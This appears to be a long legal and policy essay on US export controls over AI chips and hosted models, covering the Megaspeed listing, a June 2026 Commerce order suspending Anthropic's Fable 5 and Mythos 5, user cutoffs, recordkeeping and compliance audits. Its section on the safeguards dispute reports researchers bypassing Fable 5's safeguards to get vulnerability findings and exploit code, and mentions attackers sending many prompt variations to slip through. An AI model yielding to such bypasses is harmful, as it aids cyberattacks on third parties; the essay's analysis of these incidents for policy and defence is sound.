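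Internal records seen by Reuters cover about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals in 2024 and 2025, including deposits and loans as well as contracts. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, which it identifies as Alibaba's Singapore unit, was a frequent party. Apex had agreements for Blackwell-based systems and for computing capacity through 2028.

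If Megaspeed supplied Apex with the systems themselves, the 2023 restriction on Chinese-owned buyers probably required a licence, even in Singapore. If it only rented Apex time on them, it probably didn't need a licence until the November rule. An inspector can confirm that the chips are there by visiting the data centre, but has to read the contracts to find out who controls them.

On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four other companies to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will refuse applications by default. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not say that any diversion had occurred.

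The listing had consequences before any court could rule on the allegations. By 3 December the data centre operator DayOne had decided to cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Other rental companies also depend on landlords and chip suppliers, so they have good reason to keep contracts and tenant records they could use to respond quickly to similar suspicions.

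### Objections to the rule

BIS defends the new control as a logical extension of the existing requirement that exporters get a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. It fears that rented chips could help train or run models used for weapons design, cyber-espionage or disinformation. In its press release, BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which suggests that the White House considered it more than a technical amendment.

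Industry's first complaint is about the process. Commerce used its powers under a 2018 law to issue the rule without prior notice and comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule took effect three days after BIS released the text, although cloud companies had relied on the agency's earlier position for nearly 18 years. Advance notice might have led Chinese customers to sign long contracts before the deadline, but it would also have given BIS a chance to settle how operators should add up their customers.

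According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), Singapore's ministries said they were consulting affected companies about the cost. They added that they do not condone using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

Customers can also get around the threshold by splitting their rentals among providers. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers without passing 12 million TPP at any of them. Splitting one very large training run over ten unconnected sites would be slow and difficult, but the developer could easily run ten smaller projects or serve a finished model from all ten. Each provider would see only its own share. BIS could detect the pattern if providers also reported large covered customers below the threshold, though this would add to the providers' costs.

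The rule should still affect much of the market. Chinese companies rent about 880 times the threshold in total, according to reports IAPS cites, and replacing that would take many small contracts.

The most serious legal dispute concerns rentals that began before the rule. Morrison Foerster write that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access. The argument probably depends on what "for" means. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence for chips that are "for" a Chinese-owned company, and BIS could say that a cluster built to serve one Chinese tenant was for that tenant, whoever owned the machines.

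Operators have good grounds to dispute BIS's reading. BIS had told the industry for years that remote computing was not an export, and its May 2026 guidance allowed bona fide data centres to continue operating. Calling the November control an extension also implies that the earlier rules did not go as far. BIS's reading would be more convincing if an operator had bought the chips specifically for a Chinese customer that financed them and took the whole cluster.

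Because of the dispute, an operator that applies for a licence has to describe its existing service to an agency that may consider the original purchase of the chips unlawful. If it does not apply, it has to end the service or reduce it below the threshold by 17 February, or risk being refused new chips. An operator with one large Chinese tenant should take legal advice on the original purchase before applying.

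## Cutting off users on a government order

A new licence requirement can arrive while the goods are on the loading dock, so an exporter needs someone with the authority to stop a shipment at once. If BIS informs the pump manufacturer by letter that sales to the dye works now need a licence, a clerk puts the six pumps on hold, and the day's other orders leave as usual.

Export lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. BIS sends it privately to one company, and it takes effect without public rulemaking. The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In June 2026, the department sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to two hosted models for most of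 the world's population.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Under its terms, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not give his reasons for the restriction.

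Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running. It later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Anthropic's status page announced the suspension at 8:50 pm, according to the time recorded by IsDown (2026), an outage tracker. Accounts differ on how long the company had to act. *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) describes a 90-minute deadline for complying with the directive. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials asked in their first call that Fable 5 be withdrawn within 90 minutes. The second account fits better with Anthropic's statement that the order itself took effect immediately.

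Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 requirement for more than 100 US institutions named in an annex, including their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. The government could list the organisations that would use Mythos 5, but nobody could do that for a model open to the public.

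Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three Anthropic commitments that Lutnick cited: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

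### The dispute over the safeguards

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one.

Officials say they imposed export controls because Anthropic would not act. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Another official called export controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*. The source close to Anthropic denied any refusal and said the first call included no details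 of the problem.

*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports a further reason from an official, who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition by repairing its safeguards.

Anthropic distinguishes a narrow bypass of a model's safeguards, which unlocks one kind of behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal bypass, and that every developer's safeguards have narrow ones. It argued that a narrow bypass should not trigger the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that recalling models for narrow bypasses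 across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit demonstration. These are the company's own tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated. Anthropic says that researchers at Commerce's testing centre agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

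The published evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the bypass was. Officials had less of that evidence on the Friday evening, and if the bypass had opened up Mythos 5's full abilities, even a weekend's delay might have been harmful. That could justify a short suspension. An order that lapsed after, say, three days unless Commerce renewed it with written reasons would have addressed the same worry and limited the damage if it proved unfounded.

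Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a severity scale for bypasses. The scale would measure how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs and how easily others could find the technique. According to Anthropic, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure because weaker models did the same work. If officials and developers had already agreed on such a scale, they could have spent that Friday testing the finding instead of arguing about what it meant.

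### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

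Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. Commerce could answer that blocking China alone would not keep out a Chinese intelligence officer with an account in Toronto, but that argument would support broad restrictions on almost any online service. Lutnick did not make it in the published parts of his letter.

Both powers apply to exports, re-exports and transfers, so the order could reach ordinary users only if using a hosted model counts as one of these. BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing suggest that it does not, and they were still on BIS's website in June. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over remote access, which suggests that many in Congress think it lacks that power now.

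A separate problem is that the deemed export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable 5 users never see its weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

Commerce might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. Distillation is probably now more practical than reverse engineering, but it usually takes thousands of the model's answers, and one person's conversation transfers very little of the model.

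Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework at least "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, though he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. He separates three things Commerce might control. Model weights are the clearest case, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Individual answers might count as technology if they help someone develop or use controlled hacking tools. General access to a running model is the most doubtful case. The letter named the models rather than particular answers, so Commerce would have trouble defending it as a control on answers.

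The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. This seems a weak defence, because Anthropic has sold access to the models but never published their weights.

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a US legal technology company with employees in Canada, claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded Commerce's powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion filed its complaint on 23 June and Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the case may never settle whether access is an export.

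BIS could issue a similar order again. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had needed no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. He said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish a temporary entry on the Commerce Control List with technical criteria. Other developers would then know before release whether the entry covered their models.

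### What it would take to keep serving US users

If the order had covered only exports to other countries, Anthropic could have started by blocking foreign network addresses and kept most of its US service running, although some users abroad would have got through by disguising their location. But the order also covered deemed exports, which are releases to foreign nationals inside the US. Blocking addresses would not have worked for these users, because a Canadian on a work visa in Boston connects from the same office network as the US citizen at the next desk.

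On the letter's wording, Anthropic could have answered a request without a licence only if it came from inside the United States and the user was a citizen, a permanent resident or someone with protected status. Checking nationality alone would therefore not have been enough to decide who kept access either. An Indian citizen with a green card could have kept it while in the United States. A US citizen in Paris probably could not have, because the licence requirement covered any destination worldwide as well as any foreign person.

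To apply that rule, the company would have needed to verify each user's legal status, locate each request with reasonable reliability, and block access to one model without closing the whole account. A driving licence would often be insufficient to verify legal status because, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* notes, licences in most states do not show citizenship. A passport or green card would work better.

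Anthropic was already preparing to request identity documents from some users. HSF Kramer took this to be a response to the order, but an Anthropic engineer said the checks were unrelated, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The checks would not have solved the problem anyway. The revised policy excludes Team, Enterprise and API customers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, and thousands of people may use a single business account.

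It makes more sense for a provider to offer advance verification to customers who cannot do without the most capable models than to ask every user for proof of status. Asking everyone would leave the provider holding millions of sensitive documents for an order that may never come. A US employer could certify which of its staff qualify without sending their passports to the provider, but it would need legal advice first because US law restricts discrimination by citizenship.

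The June exemption avoided the problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic then had to identify which accounts belonged to listed organisations, which it could do from its contracts. A provider facing a similar order should propose this kind of exemption on the first day, because applying for individual licences would be unworkable for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

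### Clouds, embedded tools and agents

Anthropic also had to cut off customers who reached the models through other companies. At 9:26 pm Eastern time, Amazon Web Services posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). To keep US users of Amazon's service online, Anthropic would have needed Amazon to check the status of its customers' staff, and those customers may also have been serving the public.

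The coding service GitHub let users choose Fable 5 in ten places, including its website, its mobile apps, several code editors and an agent that works in the cloud. It suspended the model in all of them on 12 June (GitHub, 2026). GitLab, a competitor, still had Fable 5 on its menu after the model became unavailable. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident report from 13 June, describes errors for everyone who selected it and high error rates in related services. Engineers removed Fable 5 from the system, which brought the error rates down, but users still had to choose another model by hand.

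Automatic model selection can leave a company's staff unaware that they use Fable 5, because their software may request "the latest model" or send difficult questions to the strongest one available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to check aliases, routing rules and fallback settings as well as model names. It also warns that a supplier might keep sending requests to a restricted model through another service.

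Agents make it hard for a provider to tell who the user is. If an engineer in Chicago starts a coding agent on a shared API key and a colleague in Toronto gives it new instructions overnight, the provider sees the same key throughout. An agent that loses access to its model halfway through a database change may also leave the database in a worse state than before. Customers should have agents save their progress regularly, so that someone can restart the task with another model or undo it.

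If the colleague in Toronto only reads the finished code, that is probably not access to the model, but it could matter if Commerce treated individual answers as controlled technology. A company in this position should ask its provider or BIS before sharing the work abroad, at least if the code concerns cyberattacks.

### A suspension procedure

The provider and its business customers need matching procedures because neither can see all the ways people access the model. The customer's side of this table draws mainly on Greenberg Traurig's advice.

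| Step | Provider | Business customer |
|---|---|---|
| List the integrations | Every app, API name, cloud platform and reseller that offers the model, with an emergency contact for each | Every tool, script and agent that can call the model, including products from other suppliers |
| Map the users | Verified status and location of individuals; organisations with a licence or exemption | Employees, contractors and affiliates with access, and where they work |
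| Block or reroute | Refuse new requests centrally, end running sessions and instruct the platforms to do the same | Disable the model, then switch to an approved substitute |
| Record the times | Receipt of the order, each instruction and confirmation, and the last answer sent on each route | Loss of access in each tool, and the start and name of any substitute |
| Restore access | Compare the government's written notice with the models and users it covers | Wait for the provider's written confirmation, then test each tool |

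The first two steps must be complete before an order arrives. The provider should also name an officer and a deputy who can order a shutdown at any hour, since the June letter came on a Friday evening. When an order arrives, the safest sequence is to stop the model for everyone and then readmit users whose eligibility is already on file. Starting with the suspicious accounts would leave the model available to everyone the provider had not yet checked.

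A provider can rehearse a cutoff with a harmless test model. Staff would switch the model off, try to reach it through each app, platform and alias, and note any route that still returns responses. The time of the last response on each route matters most because, under the Commerce Department's interpretation, every response to a foreign person after the order took effect could be an unlicensed export.

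Customers should also choose a substitute in advance. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, but a bank or hospital may have validated a process for only one model, or made promises to its clients about where their data will go. Automatically rerouting such work could break a contract even if it keeps the service running.

Providers need to restore access as carefully as they cut it off. After 26 June, a power company on Lutnick's list could give its foreign engineers access to Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. Someone who had read only that the government was releasing Anthropic's model might have switched on the wrong one. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement was to last until BIS revised or rescinded it in a later letter. A provider should therefore wait for that letter, even if an official has already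 announced the change online.

Contracts can settle who bears the losses from a suspension. The law firm Spencer Fane observes that an 18-day suspension falls between a short outage, for which customers usually get credits, and a long one that might let them terminate. It recommends remedies that grow with the length of the suspension, starting with notice and reduced fees, then help moving to another model, and finally a right to terminate. It also advises customers to require prompt notice of any directive, because the government sends it only to the provider.

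### Comparison with a recall of goods

A new licence requirement normally stops future shipments but doesn't affect goods already delivered. If BIS restricted the pumps after delivery, the dye works could usually keep running them. Customers of a hosted model need a response from the server every time they use it, and Commerce treated that access as something it could license. The order to Anthropic therefore worked like a recall for existing customers, although Commerce wrote it as a condition on exports.

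Recalling pumps would take much longer than cutting off users. The manufacturer would have to look up serial numbers, write to each buyer and arrange transport or repairs, and some pumps would still be missing months later. But it could recall only the affected batch, or only the pumps sold to one country, without affecting its other customers. Anthropic cut off all users worldwide within hours, including US citizens in the United States, whom the order did not cover.

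R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist, such as a customs post where officials check serial numbers. The June case supports this only in part. Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint, and the company could shut off access the same evening. But it could not sort its users the way a customs officer sorts travellers by reading their papers, and it could not retrieve any answers that customers had saved during the three days Fable 5 was on sale.

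## Keeping records

The pump manufacturer keeps its file on the six pumps for at least five years so that BIS can check what it sold and to whom, and what its staff knew when they shipped the order. A hosted model provider has no invoice or bill of lading for a conversation. It may answer millions of requests a day, and its contracts with some business customers forbid it to store them.

### What US export law requires

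Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762—Recordkeeping* (2021), a company must keep the contracts, correspondence, notes, financial records and other papers that it makes or obtains in connection with an export. This includes records of negotiations, even if no sale follows. It need not keep a preliminary enquiry that it turned down, unless a prudent exporter would have expected the proposed deal to break the rules. Thirty-six kinds of routine document, such as packing certificates and cheque request forms, are exempt.

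The five years run from the latest of the export itself, any re-export or diversion the company knows about, and any other end to the transaction. If the manufacturer learns that the dye works resold the pumps in the fourth year, it must keep the file until the ninth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 762.6 Period of retention* applies the same period to services for weapons programmes under section 744.6. Once a government agency asks for a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five years have passed.

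A company may keep electronic copies, but its system must preserve the first version of each record and log every later change, including who made it and when. If the company stores scanned images, it must be able to find all the records of a transaction by a party's name, a country or a document number. BIS officials can inspect and copy the records without charge, and can subpoena a company that refuses.

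If officials find the pumps at a chemical weapons plant three years later, they can use the file to work out when the order desk screened the trading company, who put the order on hold, when the end-use statement arrived and why the compliance officer believed it. A payment from an unknown third company would suggest that someone missed a red flag. If the officer lifted the hold before the statement arrived, the manufacturer will struggle to argue that it relied on the statement.

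### How far the rule reaches AI services

The recordkeeping rules in Part 762 apply to transactions subject to the EAR. BIS has not treated the use of a hosted model as an export, so most conversations with one fall outside these rules. Developers that send unpublished weights abroad must follow them, as must overseas data centres that supply Chinese-owned customers above the November 2026 threshold. BIS amended Part 762 in the same November rule, so operators should work from the current text.

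It is hard to tell when the five years begin for a continuous service. If each month's rental is a separate transaction, the first month's records expire while the customer is still active. If the whole contract is one transaction, no records expire until five years after it ends, so the earliest records from a ten-year contract would be kept for 15 years.

Even where the rule applies, it does not clearly require a provider to keep the text of conversations. An exporter that sells a pump keeps the paperwork but does not keep a spare pump. A log entry showing that an account used a certain model on a certain day is like the invoice, and the model's answer is like the pump. But a prompt that describes a missile project is more like a letter from the buyer, which an exporter would have to keep. It is unclear whether a provider has "obtained" such a prompt if its server holds the text for a few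 seconds and then discards it.

### What developers keep now

Anthropic keeps business customers' data for periods ranging from days to years. The table combines information from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *API and data retention*.

| Record | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| API prompts and answers, most models | Up to 30 days |
| API prompts and answers, Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days by default |
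| Conversations that safety systems flag as violations | Up to 2 years |
| Safety classifiers' scores for flagged conversations | Up to 7 years |
| Activity feed for business accounts | 6 years |

OpenAI and Microsoft generally keep API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but they approve exceptions for some customers. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud provider holds the retained conversations. An investigator may therefore need to approach two companies to reconstruct one customer's use.

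Under a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic generally does not store the prompt or the answer after it returns the answer. However, it may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. The agreement also does not cover features that need storage, though customers with an agreement can still use them. For example, Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' data retention even for customers with these agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. The company acknowledged that the policy ["carries real costs for us with customers"](Anthropic).

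Anthropic softened its 30-day data retention requirement within three months. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pushback from enterprises and notes that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement that lets business customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications. The 30-day minimum remains the default for everyone else, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

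The 30-day window helps Anthropic catch misuse as it happens, while the five-year rule in Part 762 helps officials reconstruct a sale long afterwards. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. If Commerce had instead needed a hosted model's conversations from 2024, a provider with a 30-day limit would have had only the flagged ones. But if many large customers objected to keeping conversations for 30 days, a general five-year rule would probably send them to another developer, or to open models that nobody monitors.

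### A record schedule

A provider can keep different records for different periods. These recommendations apply unless a contract or a specific law requires a longer period, or an agency or court has asked for the records. Since March 2025, for example, US sanctions rules have required providers to keep records of covered transactions for ten years.

| Record | Value to an investigation | Cost | Privacy risk | Keep for |
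|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership evidence | Links an account to a person or parent company | Moderate, because staff have to check and update it | High for passports and selfies, low for company papers | Five years after the account closes; 90 days for most images of identity documents |
| Account and payment logs | Connects accounts that share a card or network | Low | Moderate, because network addresses can reveal a person's movements | Five years for payments; two years for network addresses |
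| Usage totals | Shows volume, timing and whether a customer passed a limit | Very low | Low | Five years; for compute, five years after the contract ends |
| Conversation content | Gives the best evidence of purpose | High, in security and lost customers | Very high | 30 days; two years if flagged; five years after closure if reviewers confirm serious misuse |
| Reasons for decisions on alerts | Shows what staff knew and did | Moderate, mostly staff time | Moderate, because a suspicion may be false | Five years from the decision |

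BIS's 2024 proposal for cloud customers would have required identity records for only two years after an account closed. Five years is better for ownership evidence, because a link to a restricted parent may emerge late. The provider should date each version of a customer's ownership chart, since an investigator will ask who owned the customer on a particular day. The provider has less reason to keep a passport scan once it has verified the person and recorded the result, and a thief could use the scan elsewhere. However, the provider can't check a deleted scan for forgery later, so it might keep scans longer for the few users it approves for restricted capabilities.

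Payment and network logs are most useful for finding groups of accounts, as in the distillation campaigns against Anthropic. The US agencies' September 2026 advisory described activity going back to late 2024, so a provider that deleted its network logs after a year could not have checked the earliest claims. After two years, a provider can replace each IP address in its logs with the country it came from.

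Usage totals take up little space. A daily entry of 100 bytes for each of a million accounts would take up about 183 gigabytes over five years, which fits on a laptop. A compute provider should also record which chips each customer had and which data centres were linked, so that an investigator could work out whether Chinese-owned customers passed 12 million TPP on any given day.

Storage is not the main expense for conversations either. If a provider handled a billion exchanges a day at 8 kilobytes each, five years of them would fill about 14.6 petabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing that much would cost about $290,000 a month, although coding agents' longer exchanges could multiply the figure. A breach of the archive would hurt a large developer more than this expense.

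Nearly all of that archive would also be irrelevant. In the earlier example with 10 malicious accounts in a million, it would hold the conversations of 999,990 innocent customers. Thirty days is long enough to examine many patterns of misuse, such as the stolen API key that criminals used for about three weeks. Staff can also preserve an account's conversations as soon as they open a case. If a lead arrives six months late, the provider will have lost evidence, but it will still have records of the account's owner, payments and volume of use.

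The notes on alerts are the most neglected of these records. A classifier's score does not show whether anyone read the conversation or why they closed the alert. Auditors will need the notes, and so will a provider accused of ignoring a red flag. A useful note gives the date, the classifier's version, what the reviewer read, the decision and a sentence or two of reasons. At five minutes each, notes on the 1,009 alerts in the earlier example would take about 84 hours.

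### Privacy law and court orders

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the personal data a company may keep. Under its data minimisation principle, a company may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and a related principle limits how long it may hold that data in identifiable form. People can often ask the company to erase their data, but it can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims or if EU or national law requires it to keep the data.

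A US developer cannot justify keeping the chats of a user in Germany by saying that the EAR require it, because the EAR are not EU or member-state law. It would normally have to rely on its own legitimate interests, such as preventing weapons development, and weigh them against the user's interests. This could plausibly justify keeping chats for 30 days for security, or flagged chats for longer, but it is a weak justification for keeping everyone's chats for five years.

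European export law reduces the conflict for actual exports. The EU's dual-use regulation requires exporters to keep records for at least five years from the end of the calendar year of the export. The records cover the item, the parties and, where known, the end use. EU law therefore requires a European developer that sells controlled weights abroad to keep these records, and the developer can refuse a request to erase them. The developer could still delete a user's ordinary chats on request.

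Courts can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI had to keep new logs until late September. The order did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, or customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for businesses and universities. For most other users, it suspended OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days.

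### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A company that fails may also have to sell the data it holds. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its product relied on conversations lasting weeks or months, and it stored every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company planned to auction the platform together with its users' data on 1 December.

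In November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*) asked the bankruptcy court to reject the plan. They said the data covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and linked each chat to a user's profile, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. The attorneys general pointed out that the company's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information. Only one bidder was named before the auction, and it had come into existence a day before the company picked it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

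Character.AI kept the chats for its product, not for export compliance, but a compliance archive would carry the same risk if its owner went bankrupt. The data for sale also included risk scores the company had given flagged users. Alert records can harm people even without the conversations, because a buyer might treat an old false alarm as a fact about someone. A provider should store dismissed alerts under a code instead of a name, and its contracts should bind any buyer to the original deletion dates.

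### Ways to hold less

The simplest compromise is to record the decision but not the conversation. The reviewer might write that a user asked how to keep a toxin stable in an aerosol, and that the account belonged to an asthma laboratory whose address had been verified. An investigator could then see what the provider knew and whether it acted promptly, but could not check whether the reviewer understood the conversation. For serious cases, the provider should also keep the relevant excerpts.

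Sealed storage protects content while a provider keeps it. Anthropic says that, by default, none of its staff can read the conversations it retains under the Fable policy. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. These controls guard well against curious employees, but they do not prevent a court from ordering disclosure, and if the provider went bankrupt, a buyer could change who has access. Encrypting the archive with the customer's own key would make it much less useful to a buyer, but the customer could also withhold the key from investigators.

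The same problem affects Anthropic's planned system for business customers. Its software will look for signs of weapons work or stolen credentials and send alerts directly to the customer, and customers can opt out of review by Anthropic's staff. This works for a bank whose password has leaked, but if the customer is running a weapons project, the alert warns the suspect, who also controls the logs. Because the alert is also a red flag for Anthropic, the company should keep a copy of each serious alert and require the customer to preserve the conversations that triggered it.

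Hashed logs make it possible to prove that a record is genuine without storing its text. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash. The provider stores the hash of each conversation and deletes the conversation. If police later find a saved copy on a suspect's laptop, they can hash it and look for a match in the log. If each log entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, altering an old entry creates a detectable mismatch with the next one, which would help a provider meet the EAR's requirement for unalterable records.

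Providers cannot recover an unsaved conversation from its hash. Hashing also hides short pieces of data poorly, since a modern graphics card can hash every possible ten-digit telephone number in seconds and find the match. Providers should therefore add a secret key to the calculation. European regulators will probably still treat the hashes as personal data as long as the provider holds that key.

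## Auditing the programme and reporting violations

An auditor works from the company's records. At the pump manufacturer, the auditor should come from outside the export department, so that nobody checks their own decisions.

### An export audit

The auditor takes a random sample of the year's orders and adds every order for the riskiest products or destinations. For each order, the auditor follows the file from the first enquiry to the archive. The auditor checks whether an engineer classified the pump before anyone quoted a price, whether the last screening came before shipment, and who lifted any hold and on what evidence. If the licence allowed six pumps, the auditor checks that the shipping papers also show six.

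As well as checking export files, the auditor picks payments and customs filings and looks for the export file that matches each one. Otherwise the audit would miss a sale that never had a file.

The auditor tests the screening software by entering names from the current restricted-party lists, some misspelled or in another script. Interviews show how staff act when following the manual is inconvenient. The auditor might ask an order clerk what happens if a regular customer won't name the end user, then compare the answer with the written procedure.

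Each finding needs a cause, a person responsible and a deadline. Suppose an order shipped without its final screening because the software was down that afternoon. Screening the buyer late corrects only that order's file, while blocking shipping labels until screening is complete fixes the cause. The auditor should also check every other order that shipped that afternoon and test the new control a few months later.

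### What to sample at an AI provider

An AI provider can use the same method, but it has to sample more than sales.

| Sample | Where to draw it from | What to check | Error rate to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Billing records and server logs | Current screening; for large customers, the ultimate parent | Share unscreened or with the wrong parent |
| Closed alerts | All alerts that staff dismissed or acted on | Whether a second reviewer reaches the same decision | Share wrongly dismissed; share wrongly acted on |
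| Vetted users | Everyone with restricted access | Identity, current employer, and use within the approved project | Share who should have lost access |
| Rented clusters | The inventory of chips in use | Owner, total processing performance and links between sites | Share with a wrong owner or total |

A provider with only 40 large clusters should check them all. For alerts, the second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision. The second reviewer should also know the subject, because two people without training in virology, for example, could easily agree on the same wrong answer.

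Auditors can test the rest of the system with planted cases. They might open accounts under a listed company's name, a misspelling of that name, and the name of an unlisted subsidiary. Another set of accounts could share one payment card and send similar requests at the same times. Airports test screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. Only a few people should know which cases are planted, and the test conversations should use harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests.

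If the provider catches 45 of 50 planted cases, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%, so it should publish the number of cases with the rate. Planted cases test only the tricks that the auditors thought of, so outsiders should design some of the cases.

The provider should report false alarms as well as missed cases, since it could catch every planted test case but suspend many legitimate customers in the process. It should also report how long alerts wait for a decision. BIS's 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to certify their programmes every year, and including these figures would make such a certification more informative.

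### How many alerts to check

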